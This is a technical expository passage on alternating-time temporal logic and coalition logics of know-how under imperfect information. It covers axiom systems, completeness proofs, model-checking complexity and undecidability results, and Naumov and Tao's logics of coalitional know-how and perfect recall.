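- Induction for "always": ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(θ → (φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xθ)) → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(θ → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ).
- Fixpoint for "until": ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ) ↔ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ)).
- Induction for "until": ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xθ)) → θ) → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ) → θ).

There are three rules. One is modus ponens. Another derives ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xψ from φ → ψ, and the third derives ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Gφ from φ.

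The fixpoint axioms alone are too weak. Suppose a system has a single state, which leads only to itself, and p is false there. The fixpoint axiom for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp would still allow this formula to be true, because it only requires that p is true now or that A can move to a state where the formula is true. Induction for "until" excludes this. If we take θ to be p, the premise holds in the system, and the conclusion is that A can eventually achieve p only where p is already true. Induction for "always" guarantees that A can keep φ true forever if some condition θ that implies φ holds and A can always preserve θ for one more step.

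The completeness proof needs induction for the same reason. As before, it starts from a consistent formula and builds a system in which that formula is true. The states come from maximal consistent subsets of a finite list of relevant formulas, and the one-step axioms are used to define the actions available at each state. The difficult part is ensuring that, at every state whose set contains ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp, coalition A has a strategy that guarantees p will eventually hold.

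A set is good if there is a finite tree of moves from it in which A's choices lead to p on every branch. Any set that contains p is good. So is any set from which A can force the next set to be good, since the trees for the next sets can be attached to A's first move. Let θ be the formula that describes all the good sets. These two facts give the premise of induction for "until", so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp implies θ, and every set that contains ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp is good. The proofs for navigability use a chain of sets traced back from the goal to reach a similar conclusion.

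### Which axioms survive

Under imperfect information, the answer depends on whether ability is objective or subjective. It is the same for ir and iR strategies.

| Axiom | Perfect information | Objective ability | Subjective ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some outcome, No impossible outcome | sound | sound | sound |
| Joint control | sound | sound | unsound |
| Superadditivity | sound | sound | unsound |
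| Both fixpoint axioms | sound | left to right only | neither direction |
| Induction for "always" | sound | unsound | unsound |
| Induction for "until" | sound | sound | unsound |

(For the subjective column, the empty coalition considers only the actual state, since its formulas are about what happens whatever anyone does.)

Objective ability keeps all the one-step axioms because uniformity does not restrict a single move from a single state. It also keeps the axioms for drawing conclusions from a long-term ability, but it loses the principles for inferring a long-term ability from one-step abilities. In the bank robber example, let θ and φ both mean "the robber is not trapped". In every state where this is true, the robber has some action that keeps it true for one more step, so the premise of induction for "always" holds. But before the banker sets the code, the robber has no uniform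 strategy for staying out of the vault forever, because the two possible codes require different actions in states that look the same.

Even some one-step laws fail under subjective ability. Joint control fails once the banker has set the code, because the right number would open the safe but the agents have no joint action that works from both states the robber considers possible. Superadditivity and the law of growth both fail because a new member of the coalition may be unable to rule out a state where the plan fails. Induction for "always" fails if φ is true and will stay true, but the agent cannot rule out that φ is false now.

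Induction for "until" fails in the shooting gallery whose cells close after the man has seen the duck. Let θ be "the duck has been shot". Before the hit, the man never has the subjective ability to hit the duck in one step, so the axiom's premise holds. The axiom would then imply that he can eventually hit the duck only if he has already hit it, but at the start he knows how to hit it eventually.

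These failures affect the completeness proof at two points. For objective ability, one can no longer attach the trees for the next sets to A's first move, because the trees may prescribe different actions in indistinguishable states. A set from which A can force a good set therefore need not be good, and the induction cannot start. For subjective ability, a promise may also disappear from one state to the next, because the formulas true in a state do not record which strategy the agent is following. For example, the man's state after the cells close no longer contains ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F shot, although his original strategy is still on course to succeed.

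### Pooled knowledge, perfect recall and the past

Letting a coalition act as a single agent recovers some of the lost laws. *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (Dima, Enea and Guelev, 2010) defines such a logic. In this logic, a virtual supervisor receives everything the coalition's members observe and tells each of them only what to do, so they do not keep one another's information when the coalition dissolves.

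A coalition's strategy depends on its members' pooled history of observations, and must succeed from every history that the coalition cannot distinguish from the actual one. The relevant group knowledge is therefore distributed knowledge. Superadditivity is sound again, since adding members can only rule out more histories. Formulas are true or false at a point in a history, which includes the coalition's own actions, so evaluating an inner formula does not reset memory.

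The fixpoint law still fails, because a coalition may achieve its goal without noticing. Suppose an agent starts a hidden lamp that flashes once, after either one step or two. After one step, the agent can be sure that the lamp flashes now or later. If the lamp has not flashed yet, the fixpoint law requires the agent to still have this ability one step later. But by then, as far as the agent knows, the only flash may already be over, so the agent can no longer be sure of a flash now or later.

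Dima and colleagues observe that if every state has only finitely many possible successors, the coalition eventually knows that it must have achieved its goal. After two steps, the agent knows that the lamp has flashed at some point. This is a fact about the past, and a language that can express such facts can state a goal that the coalition can recognise. If the lamp could wait for any number of steps, the agent might never know that it had flashed.

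Guelev, Dima and Enea (2011), in *An Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Perfect Recall and Past*, added past operators and gave a proof system. Their language includes distributed knowledge, and agents' abilities depend on pooled knowledge and perfect recall. They proved completeness for a large part of the language. If every state has finitely many successors, the other constructs can be defined within that part, and further axioms express these definitions. They also gave a complete system for a "flat" part of the language, which includes the remaining constructs but restricts how they can be combined.

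*Epistemic ATL with Perfect Recall, Past and Strategy Contexts* (Guelev and Dima, 2012) added strategy contexts to this approach. In ordinary ATL, agents abandon their strategies when a nested ability formula is evaluated. A strategy context records the agents' current strategies, so a formula can let some agents choose new ones while others keep theirs. The logic again uses distributed knowledge and perfect recall. Guelev and Dima proved strong completeness for the part of the language without "until", meaning that every formula that follows from a set of premises, even an infinite set, can be derived from it.

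Strong completeness is impossible for a logic that can express "eventually". The premises "p will eventually be true", "p is false now", "p will be false after one step", "p will be false after two steps" and so on cannot all be true together, but any finite number of them can. A proof uses only finitely many premises, so no sound proof system can derive a contradiction from them.

### Full ATL with memoryless strategies

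None of these results covers ordinary ATL with memoryless uniform strategies. In 2013, Bulling and Jamroga mentioned only two relevant axiomatisations, one for the basic logic and one for a variant with imperfect information. They said there was little work on such questions and described their comparison of valid formulas as a first step towards algorithms for satisfiability under imperfect information.

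Later work leaves open whether full ATL for ir strategies has a complete proof system and whether its validity problem is decidable. Goranko (2024), in *Logics for temporal strategic reasoning with incomplete and imperfect information*, uses the fixpoint law to separate the formulas valid for Ir strategies from those valid for ir strategies, but gives neither a complete axiom system for ir nor an algorithm for deciding validity. The newest complexity results concern the truth of formulas in given systems, not their validity.

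### Checking one system without memory

Model checking means deciding whether a formula is true in a given system. With perfect information, this takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula.

Jamroga and Dix proved in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete* that model checking for ir strategies is Δ₂ᵖ-complete. The class Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can repeatedly consult a solver for problems in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short, easily checked proofs. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

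The algorithm, which goes back to Schobbens, starts with the innermost ability formulas. For each one, it guesses a uniform strategy, deletes the transitions that the strategy rules out, and checks whether every remaining path satisfies the goal. It then treats the result as a new proposition and moves outward.

To show that the problem is at least as hard as NP, Jamroga and Dix turn a propositional formula into a game. Take

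(x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃).

A refuter picks one of the two clauses. A verifier then picks a variable from that clause and declares it true or false, and wins if her choice makes the clause true. She cannot distinguish between states that concern the same variable, so her uniform strategy must assign the variable the same value whichever clause the refuter picked. She can be sure of winning exactly when some assignment, such as x₁ and x₂ both true, satisfies the whole formula. With perfect information she could win even for x₁ ∧ ¬x₁, by declaring x₁ true when the refuter picks the first clause and false when he picks the second.

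Jamroga and Dix had earlier claimed that the whole problem was in NP, but their algorithm handled negation incorrectly. Guessing a strategy can show that an ability exists, but not that it is missing. For ATL without negation, the problem is NP-complete. The full language can nest questions about ability so that the answer to one affects the next, which makes the problem Δ₂ᵖ-complete, as Schobbens had conjectured.

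Vester found that strategies with a fixed bound on the number of memory states have the same model-checking complexity as memoryless ones. In *I Would If I Could*, Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026) prove that model checking also becomes no harder in a logic whose formulas can grant actions to agents and revoke them. This logic can express, for instance, that two robots could open a stuck drawer if the second were given the action for opening it.

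### Systems described by variables

These results measure difficulty against the size of a complete list of the system's states and transitions. In practice, tools usually receive a much shorter description. For example, thirty true-or-false variables can describe more than a billion states.

He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* that model checking ATL with ir strategies is P^NEXP-complete when the input is such a description. P^NEXP is the counterpart of Δ₂ᵖ with a more powerful solver, which handles problems in NEXP, where positive answers may have exponentially long proofs. The result corrects an earlier paper by Huang, Chen and Su, which had claimed that the problem was NEXP-complete.

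| Language, with ir strategies | Listed states, objective | Listed states, subjective | Short description, objective | Short description, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | P | between NP and Δ₂ᵖ | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| ATL | Δ₂ᵖ | Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP | P^NEXP |
| ATL* | PSPACE | PSPACE | P^NEXP | P^NEXP |

P stands for polynomial time and PSPACE for polynomial memory. In the first row, objective ability is easier because uniformity does not restrict a single move from a single state. Subjective ability requires the same move to work from every state that looks like the current one, and a short description may produce exponentially many such states.

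According to earlier work that He and colleagues cite, ATL takes exponential time on a compact modelling language even when agents have perfect information.

### A Turing machine run by two agents

No algorithm can model-check ATL for coalitions with imperfect information and perfect recall. The inventors of ATL announced this result, crediting it to unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

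Dima and Ţiplea start with a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. At any moment, the machine is in one of finitely many internal states and its head is at one cell of the tape. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine will ever halt. For each machine, they construct a finite system with three agents in which ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok is true at the start exactly when the machine runs for ever on an empty tape.

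Agent 3's choices determine which tape cell, or which gap between two neighbouring cells, a history represents. Together, the histories of a given length represent the whole tape at one moment. Agents 1 and 2 must play the actions that correspond to the machine's computation, and any mistake leads to a state where ok is false.

The crucial part is moving the head from one cell to the next. Suppose the machine changes from state q to state q′ and moves right.

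1. In the history for the head's current cell, agent 1 has to play an action that names this move.
2. Agent 1 cannot tell this history from the one for the gap to the right, so it plays the same action there. The gap then records the move.
3. One step later, agent 2 has to play the recorded move in the history for the gap.
4. Agent 2 cannot tell this history from the one for the next cell, so it plays the same action there too. The next cell now contains the head, in state q′.

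For a move to the left, the agents exchange roles. The agents can follow the machine's computation forever if it never halts, but if it halts, they have no correct action left and cannot avoid the error.

The construction uses the agents' uncertainty to pass information between neighbouring cells. Agent 1's uncertainty connects a cell to a gap, and agent 2's connects the gap to the next cell. A short chain of this kind prevented two agents from combining their plans in the earlier four-state example, but here the chain grows with the tape.

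The strategies are simple to compute, and Dima and Ţiplea attribute the undecidability mainly to imperfect information. Their proof covers both objective and subjective ability. Vester showed that model checking remains undecidable when each agent's memory must be finite but can be arbitrarily large.

Despite this result, Goranko notes that the search for a joint plan is still semi-decidable when the task is to reach a goal. If a strategy guarantees ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F goal in a finite system, it always succeeds within some fixed number of rounds, so the agents need only finite memory. A computer can try strategies with more and more memory until it finds one that works, but it may search for ever if there is none. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G ok, a computer can discover that no strategy works, because every strategy then fails within some fixed number of rounds, but it cannot in general confirm that a strategy will work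 for ever.

Other restrictions make model checking decidable. Dima and colleagues prove this for coalitions that pool their observations, since all members then share the same uncertainty. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022) lists two further cases: agents whose knowledge forms a hierarchy, and systems in which agents broadcast their information.

### From checking to validity

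Model checking is the problem of deciding whether a formula is true in a given system, and a formula is valid if it is true in all systems. For perfect information, model checking and validity are both decidable. *Satisfiability in Alternating-time Temporal Logic* (van Drimmelen 2003) proved that every satisfiable formula is true in a tree with a bounded number of branches at each point, which yields an exponential-time algorithm for satisfiability. The algorithm also decides validity, because a formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable.

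This time bound assumed a fixed set of agents. If the agents may vary with the formula, van Drimmelen's construction takes doubly exponential time. Walther, Lutz and colleagues showed in *ATL Satisfiability is Indeed ExpTime-Complete* that exponential time is enough in this case too.

The model-checking results for imperfect information do not settle whether validity is decidable. For ir strategies, the double search through proofs and finite systems that works for navigation with bounded memory would also decide validity, but only if ATL had a complete proof system and every invalid formula failed in some finite system. Bulling and Jamroga knew of proofs of the second condition only for perfect information with perfect recall.

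For iR strategies, this method fails because no algorithm can always determine whether a formula is true in a given finite system. Validity can still be decidable, and a complete proof system can still exist. One example is a language whose only formula is ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok. Dima and Ţiplea's construction shows that checking this formula in a given system is undecidable, but deciding whether it is valid is trivial, because it is false wherever ok is false.

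Easy checking does not guarantee a proof system either. A computer can always check whether a first-order formula is true in a given finite structure, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no proof system captures exactly the formulas true in all finite structures.

### First-Order Coalition Logic

A recent logic has a complete proof system although no algorithm decides which of its formulas are satisfiable. Catta, Galimullin and Murano (2025), in *First-Order Coalition Logic*, let formulas refer to actions directly. For two agents, ((x, y))φ means that φ is true after the first agent performs x and the second performs y. The one-step ability ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Xφ then becomes

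∃x ∀y ((x, y))φ.

Quantifiers may come in any order, and agents may share an action. The formula ∃x ((x, x))φ means that some action leads to φ if both agents perform it. Catta and colleagues describe two systems that satisfy the same formulas of the usual one-step logic of coalitions but differ on a formula of this kind. In one system, the agents leave the initial state by performing the same action, and in the other they leave it by performing different actions.

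Model checking for this logic is PSPACE-complete. Catta and colleagues prove that its axiom system is sound and complete, and they describe the system as the first for any variant of Strategy Logic, a family of languages that quantify explicitly over strategies.

The result assumes perfect information, since the systems contain no indistinguishability relations. It also covers only the next step, so it avoids the induction that causes difficulty in ATL. Full Strategy Logic includes long-term goals, and researchers had assumed since 2010 that it could have no complete proof system whose proofs a computer can check. Catta and colleagues reopened this question while studying satisfiability for their own logic. They report a conjecture that no such proof system exists for Basic Strategy Logic, a simpler relative that keeps the long-term goals but gives each agent its own strategy variable.

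## Coalitions that know how to achieve a goal in one step

Several other one-step logics also have complete proof systems and, unlike First-Order Coalition Logic, allow imperfect information. Most of them extend Coalition Logic, the basic logic of what groups can bring about in a single round.

### Coalition Logic

The formula S_Cφ says that coalition C has a joint action that makes φ true in the next state, whatever the other agents do. This is the ATL formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ in shorter notation. Pauly, in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, gave a complete proof system for this language and showed that its satisfiability problem is PSPACE-complete. Besides the tautologies, there are five axioms:

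- S_C⊤.
- ¬S_C⊥.
- ¬S_∅¬φ → S_Agtφ.
- S_Cφ ∧ S_Dψ → S_{C∪D}(φ ∧ ψ), where C and D are disjoint.
- S_C(φ ∧ ψ) → S_Cφ ∧ S_Cψ.

The first four are the one-step axioms of ATL. Under the fifth, a coalition that can achieve two things at once can achieve each of them. The rules are modus ponens and replacing a goal with a provably equivalent one.

The second and fourth axioms imply that two disjoint coalitions can never ensure opposite results, since together they would then ensure a contradiction. But it may be that neither a coalition C nor its opponents can ensure whether φ holds. If C cannot ensure φ, its opponents have an answer to each of C's joint actions, but they may need different answers to different actions. A single coalition also cannot always combine its guarantees. S_C(φ → ψ) and S_Cφ do not imply S_Cψ because, as Shanxia Wang (2026) explains in *A Logic of Inability*, C may need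 one joint action for the first goal and another for the second.

Pauly's models can leave out actions and list, for each state and coalition, the sets of states into which the coalition can force the system. The list must satisfy conditions that match the axioms. With finitely many states, every list that satisfies these conditions comes from some game in which agents choose actions.

*A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies three assumptions behind Coalition Logic: every coalition always has an available joint action, disjoint coalitions can always combine their joint actions, and a joint action of all the agents has exactly one outcome. The paper drops all three and proves completeness for the laws that remain. The know-how logics of Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao keep the first two assumptions and drop the third.

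### Three statements about a fork in the road

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, describe an agent at a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. In state u the left road leads to prosperity, and in state v the right road does. The agent cannot tell the two states apart, so it does not know which road leads to prosperity.

Let p mean that the agent has reached prosperity. In each state some action leads to p, so S_ap is true. The agent knows this, so K_aS_ap is also true. But no single action leads to p in both states, so the agent does not know how to reach prosperity, which Naumov and Tao write as ¬H_ap. If the left road led to prosperity in v as well, H_ap would be true, even though the agent still could not tell u from v.

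Their systems resemble concurrent game structures, except that every agent has the same actions in every state and a joint action of all the agents may have several possible results. A coalition pools its information, so it cannot distinguish two states if none of its members can. In a state w:

- K_Cφ is true if φ is true in every state that C cannot distinguish from w.
- S_Cφ is true if C has a joint action that is certain to make φ true in the next state when C performs it in w.
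- H_Cφ is true if C has one joint action that is certain to make φ true in the next state from every state that C cannot distinguish from w.

So S_C is objective ability for a single step, and H_C is subjective ability for a coalition with distributed knowledge.

An agent can also have a strategy without knowing that it has one. Suppose that a and b each vote left or right at the fork, and they go left unless both vote right. Agent b can tell u from v, but a cannot. In u, agent a can ensure prosperity by voting left. In v, a cannot ensure it alone, because taking the right road also requires b's vote. So in u, S_ap is true but K_aS_ap is false, while b has know-how.

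In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, three agents decide by majority vote. They need to go left in u and right in v and in a third state, u′. Agent a cannot tell u from v, c cannot tell v from u′, and b cannot tell any of the three apart. Suppose that the actual state is v. Any two agents form a majority, but what they know depends on who they are:

| Coalition | States it considers possible | Joint action that works | Know-how? |
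|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | u, v | left in u, right in v | no |
| b and c | v, u′ | right in both | yes |
| a and c | v | right | yes |

Agents a and b know that they have a strategy but not what it is. Agents b and c also cannot identify the state, but the same action works in both states they consider possible.

### The axioms

Naumov and Tao's proof system has the tautologies and eleven axioms:

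1. Truth: K_Cφ → φ.
2. Negative Introspection: ¬K_Cφ → K_C¬K_Cφ.
3. Distributivity: K_C(φ → ψ) → (K_Cφ → K_Cψ).
4. Monotonicity: K_Cφ → K_Dφ, where C ⊆ D.
5. Cooperation: S_C(φ → ψ) → (S_Dφ → S_{C∪D}ψ), where C and D are disjoint.
6. Strategic Negative Introspection: ¬H_Cφ → K_C¬H_Cφ.
7. Epistemic Cooperation: H_C(φ → ψ) → (H_Dφ → H_{C∪D}ψ), where C and D are disjoint.
8. Strategic Truth: H_Cφ → S_Cφ.
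9. Epistemic Determinicity: H_C(φ → ψ) → (K_CS_∅φ → H_Cψ).
10. Empty Coalition: K_∅φ → H_∅φ.
11. Nontermination: ¬S_C⊥.

The rules are modus ponens and two rules that derive K_Cφ and H_Cφ from φ.

The first four axioms are the standard laws of distributed knowledge. Cooperation is Pauly's fourth axiom in another form. If one coalition can ensure that φ implies ψ and the other can ensure φ, then together they can ensure ψ. Pauly's third axiom is missing because joint actions may have several results. If the environment determines whether a joint action leads to a state where p is true or one where q is true, all the agents together may be able to ensure "p or q" without being able to ensure p.

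The empty coalition has no information, so it considers every state possible. K_∅φ therefore means that φ is true in every state of the system, and H_∅φ means that φ is true after every transition. S_∅φ is weaker and means only that φ is true after every transition from the current state.

Epistemic Determinicity is the principle that if C knows φ is unavoidable, it can count on φ when it pursues another goal. Naumov and Tao call this perhaps the most unexpected of their principles. It does not follow from Epistemic Cooperation. If C knows φ is unavoidable, it knows how to achieve φ, since any action will do. But Epistemic Cooperation applies only to disjoint coalitions, so we cannot use it to combine H_Cφ with H_C(φ → ψ). The combination is safe here only because φ will hold whatever C does.

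A coalition may know that something is unavoidable even when none of its members knows it. In one of Naumov and Tao's systems, p is certain to be true after the next step from state v. In v, agent a cannot rule out a state u where this is not certain, and agent b cannot rule out another such state, u′. But a can rule out u′ and b can rule out u, so together they know that p will be true after the next step.

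### Why cooperation is sound, and how know-how implies knowledge

To see why Epistemic Cooperation is sound, suppose that H_C(φ → ψ) and H_Dφ are true in w. Then C has a joint action s₁ that guarantees φ → ψ from every state C considers possible, and D has a joint action s₂ that guarantees φ from every state D considers possible. Let C ∪ D perform both actions, which is possible because no agent belongs to both coalitions.

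If C ∪ D considers a state w′ possible, then C and D each do too, because pooling information only rules states out. Any next state from w′ is a possible result of both s₁ and s₂, so φ → ψ, φ, and therefore ψ are true there. Hence H_{C∪D}ψ is true in w. As with Superadditivity for subjective ability in ATL, the argument depends on the coalition pooling its information.

The axioms say that a coalition without know-how knows that it lacks it. They do not say directly that a coalition with know-how knows that it has it, but one can derive this:

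1. ¬H_Cφ → K_C¬H_Cφ, by Strategic Negative Introspection.
2. ¬K_C¬H_Cφ → H_Cφ, by contraposition from line 1.
3. K_C¬K_C¬H_Cφ → K_CH_Cφ, from line 2 by the rule for K_C and Distributivity.
4. H_Cφ → ¬K_C¬H_Cφ, by contraposition from Truth.
5. ¬K_C¬H_Cφ → K_C¬K_C¬H_Cφ, by Negative Introspection.
6. H_Cφ → K_CH_Cφ, from lines 4, 5 and 3.

With Strategic Truth, line 6 also gives H_Cφ → K_CS_Cφ, so know-how implies knowing that a strategy exists. The fork shows that the converse fails.

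Another derivable law is that a coalition keeps its know-how when more agents join it. If C ⊆ D, the agents in D but not in C trivially know how to achieve φ → φ, so Epistemic Cooperation gives H_Cφ → H_Dφ.

### A tree of states

The truth of these formulas varies from state to state, so in the canonical system each state needs its own maximal consistent set. For the knowledge of individual agents, the usual construction makes two states indistinguishable to a if their sets contain the same formulas of the form K_aφ. This does not work for distributed knowledge, because two sets may contain the same K_a formulas and the same K_b formulas while only one of them contains K_{a,b}p. The construction would make the corresponding states indistinguishable to both agents, and therefore to the coalition {a, b}, so K_{a,b}p would have to be true in both or in neither.

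Naumov and Tao solve this by arranging the states in a tree and labeling each edge with a coalition. If an edge is labeled C and the parent's set contains K_Cφ, the child's set must contain φ. An agent cannot distinguish two states if it belongs to the coalition on every edge of the path between them.

A tree has only one path between any two states, so if two states look alike to both a and b, every label on that path contains both agents. The axioms for knowledge then ensure that the maximal consistent sets at the two states agree about what a and b know together. In a graph with several paths between two states, a could be in every label on one path and b in every label on another, with no path whose labels all contain both. The same maximal consistent set can occur at many places in the tree.

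### Voting for formulas

In the proofs for navigability, the canonical system has a special action for each statement that should be true. Here, each agent votes for a formula and also names a state, which Naumov and Tao call a key. The key is the agent's guess about where the system is. A transition from w to w′ is possible if it respects two rules:

- If S_Cφ is in w's set, and every member of C votes for φ and names w, then φ must be in the set of w′.
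- If H_Cφ is in w's set, and every member of C votes for φ with any keys, then φ must be in the set of w′.

The keys represent the difference between having a strategy and having know-how. At the canonical counterpart of the fork, an agent that votes for p will get p in u if it names u, and in v if it names v. The agent has a winning vote in each state but cannot tell which one to cast.

If H_Cφ is in w's set, then so is K_CH_Cφ, by the derived theorem. So H_Cφ is in the set of every state that C cannot distinguish from w, and voting for φ works in all of them.

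For the converse, suppose S_Cψ is not in w's set. We must show that, however C votes, there is a next state where ψ is false. We start with ¬ψ and add every formula that groups within C could force by these votes. We let the agents outside C vote for a tautology, so they force nothing new. Each agent votes for only one formula, so the groups behind different formulas are disjoint. If the added formulas together implied ψ, Cooperation would therefore put S_Cψ in w's set, contradicting our assumption. So the collection is consistent, and we can extend it to the set of a suitable next state.

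### Two states at once

The know-how operator needs a different construction because its definition at a state w refers to two other states. If H_Cψ is not in w's set, then for every way C might vote, there must be a state w′ that C cannot distinguish from w and a state w″ that can follow w′ under that vote, where ψ is false.

If w′ were chosen first, its set might contain S_∅ψ, and then ψ would be true in every next state. Naumov and Tao therefore build the sets X for w′ and Y for w″ together. They say that X and Y are in harmony if X does not imply, for any finite part of Y, that the formulas in that part cannot all be true in the next state.

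At first, X contains everything C knows in w, and Y contains ¬ψ and the formulas that C's votes force through know-how. Suppose these sets are not in harmony. Then for some conjunction χ of formulas in Y, C knows that ¬χ is unavoidable, so K_CS_∅¬χ is in w's set. By Epistemic Cooperation, the formulas behind C's votes give H_C(¬χ → ψ). Epistemic Determinicity then yields H_Cψ, which contradicts the assumption. The proof needs the unexpected axiom for this step.

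Next, for each formula φ in turn, Naumov and Tao add either ¬S_∅φ to X or φ to Y, and they prove that at least one of these additions preserves harmony. In the end, Y contains every formula that is unavoidable according to X.

Some members of C may still have happened to name w′ as their key, which could let them force a formula that is not in Y. To prevent this, Naumov and Tao put n + 1 copies of w′ in the tree, where n is the number of members of C, and join the copies by edges labelled C so that the coalition cannot tell them apart. The members name at most n states, so at least one copy is not named by any of them, and this copy serves as w′.

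The proof also works for infinite sets of premises, so the logic is strongly complete. ATL is not strongly complete because it can express "eventually", which a one-step language cannot. Naumov and Tao leave the computational complexity of the logic open.

### What a coalition knows after it acts

The agents so far remember nothing beyond what their current state records. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall*, give a complete logic for agents that remember everything they have observed and done. The logic has the operators K and H but not S. Formulas are true or false at histories, which include every agent's votes. Votes are private, so each agent remembers only its own.

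The same state can now come with different know-how, depending on how the agent got there.

Compared with the other laws for K and H, perfect recall requires only one new axiom:

H_Dφ → H_DK_Cφ, where D ⊆ C and C is nonempty.

If D knows how to make φ true, then D knows how to bring about a state in which C as a whole knows that φ is true. Not every member of C has to take part. They only need to pool their memories afterwards, since these include what D knew and how D voted.

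For soundness, suppose D carries out its plan for φ, and consider any history that C cannot then distinguish from the actual one. Since C has at least one member, who remembers how many steps there have been, this history also ends with a step. Before that step, D could not distinguish this history from the actual one, and D cast the same votes in both. D's plan works from all such histories, so φ is true at the end of this one too. The empty coalition is an exception because it has no memory and cannot tell whether a step has taken place.

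A version of the fork refutes the axiom for agents without recall. The agent now starts in s, which it can recognise, and chooses which of the two look-alike states to enter:

| State | Left leads to | Right leads to | Is q true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | u | v | no |
| u | prosperity | death | yes |
| v | death | prosperity | no |

In s, going left leads to u, where q is true, and going right leads to v, where q is false. The agent therefore knows in s how to make q true. But in u it cannot rule out that it is in v, so it does not know that q is true. So H_aq is true in s and H_aK_aq is false. The agent also knows how to reach a state from which some road leads to prosperity, but not how to reach one where it knows which road to take. With perfect recall, it would remember having gone left and so would know that it is in u.

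The memory must include the agent's actions, because an agent that remembered only its observations would have the same memories in u and v, and the axiom would still fail. Remembering only observations also caused the earlier problem with truly perfect recall in ATL.

If K_Cφ is not in the set at the end of a history, the completeness proof has to construct a whole second history that C cannot distinguish from the first and that ends with φ false. Naumov and Tao start with a suitable last state and work backwards. At each step, they look for an earlier state that C cannot distinguish from the corresponding state in the first history, and from which the same votes by C could lead to the state they already have.

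Their definition of the canonical votes is slightly too weak for this step. When the members of D vote for φ, the definition ensures that φ is true afterwards but not that they know it, so there may be no suitable earlier state. We can fix this by having each vote name a coalition as well as a formula. If H_Dφ is in the current set and every member of D votes for φ and names D, the next set must contain K_Cφ for every nonempty C that includes D. The perfect-recall axiom guarantees that a consistent next set exists, and the rest of the proof works.

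### Two different marks of memory

Transitivity is the law of navigability that distinguishes agents with perfect recall. It concerns the composition of plans, whereas the perfect-recall axiom concerns a single step, after which the agent can work out what it has just achieved. If an agent recognises every state of a finite system, both laws hold even without memory, so neither can show whether the agent has any.

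When an agent cannot tell some states apart, a system can satisfy either law while violating the other. If every action in u and v in the last example instead leads back to s, a memoryless agent can get from either class to the other, so Transitivity cannot fail, but the agent still cannot know that it has made q true.

Suppose the only propositions in the five-room example are the views. Then every formula built from them with K and H has the same truth value in a1 and a2, so the agent knows every such formula that is true. The perfect-recall axiom therefore holds for an agent without memory, but Transitivity fails on the way from x through y to z.

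For agents with perfect recall, the valid statements of the form A ▷ B are the same whether or not the agents can tell all states apart. In the language with K and H, the valid formulas differ, because p → K_ap is valid when agents can tell all states apart but not when they only have perfect recall.

The axiom distinguishes agents with memory from those without it only under this definition of know-how. In some logics, know-how also requires the coalition to know afterwards that it has succeeded. H_Cφ → H_CK_Cφ then follows from the definition, so it is valid even for agents without memory. This stricter requirement becomes important for goals that take several steps.

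### Two other complete systems

Thomas Ågotnes and Natasha Alechina had earlier published a complete epistemic coalition logic, which combines S_C with knowledge operators. As Naumov and Tao point out, it does not require a coalition to know anything about its strategy, so it needs no axioms that connect knowledge with ability. The logic can express that the agent at the fork knows a good road exists, but not that the agent lacks know-how. In an extended version, Ågotnes and Alechina added a complete system for know-how and knowledge of single agents. Naumov and Tao's logic combines the two systems, extends know-how to coalitions with distributed knowledge and adds Epistemic Determinicity.

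Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2009), in *What groups do, can do, and know they can do*, take a different approach from the philosophy of action. They evaluate formulas at a state paired with the actions the agents are performing there. The formula [J]φ means that the agents in J see to it that φ, so φ is true given what they are doing, whatever the others do. Its dual for the empty coalition, ⟨∅⟩φ, means that φ would be true under some choice of actions in the current state. The formula ⟨∅⟩[J]Xφ therefore means that J can ensure φ in the next state.

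Knowledge also applies to these combinations of states and actions, so an agent may know what it is doing without knowing which state it is in. In an example, a light is off, but Ann is blind and does not know whether it is on. In one version, she is pressing a button that turns the light on or leaves it on. In the other, she is flipping a switch that turns the light on if it is off and off if it is on.

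| Formula | Meaning | Button | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨∅⟩[Ann]X on | some choice of Ann's would ensure light | true | true |
| K_Ann⟨∅⟩[Ann]X on | Ann knows that some choice would | true | true |
| ⟨∅⟩K_Ann[Ann]X on | Ann has a choice that she would know ensures light | true | false |
| K_Ann[Ann]X on | Ann knows that she is now ensuring light | true | false |

The third formula expresses know-how, and the fourth also expresses that Ann is using it. None of the other one-step logics described here can express what an agent is actually doing.

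The order of the operators expresses know-how, for which Naumov and Tao use a special operator. The operator ⟨∅⟩ expresses "there is an action", K_Ann expresses "in every state that looks the same", and [Ann] expresses "whatever happens". All three are ordinary operators with simple laws. By the main axiom about groups, if J sees to it that all the other agents see to it that φ, then φ was settled anyway, because agents choose independently. No axioms link knowledge with action, and completeness follows from a general theorem by Henrik Sahlqvist about axioms of a certain form, without a construction like harmony.

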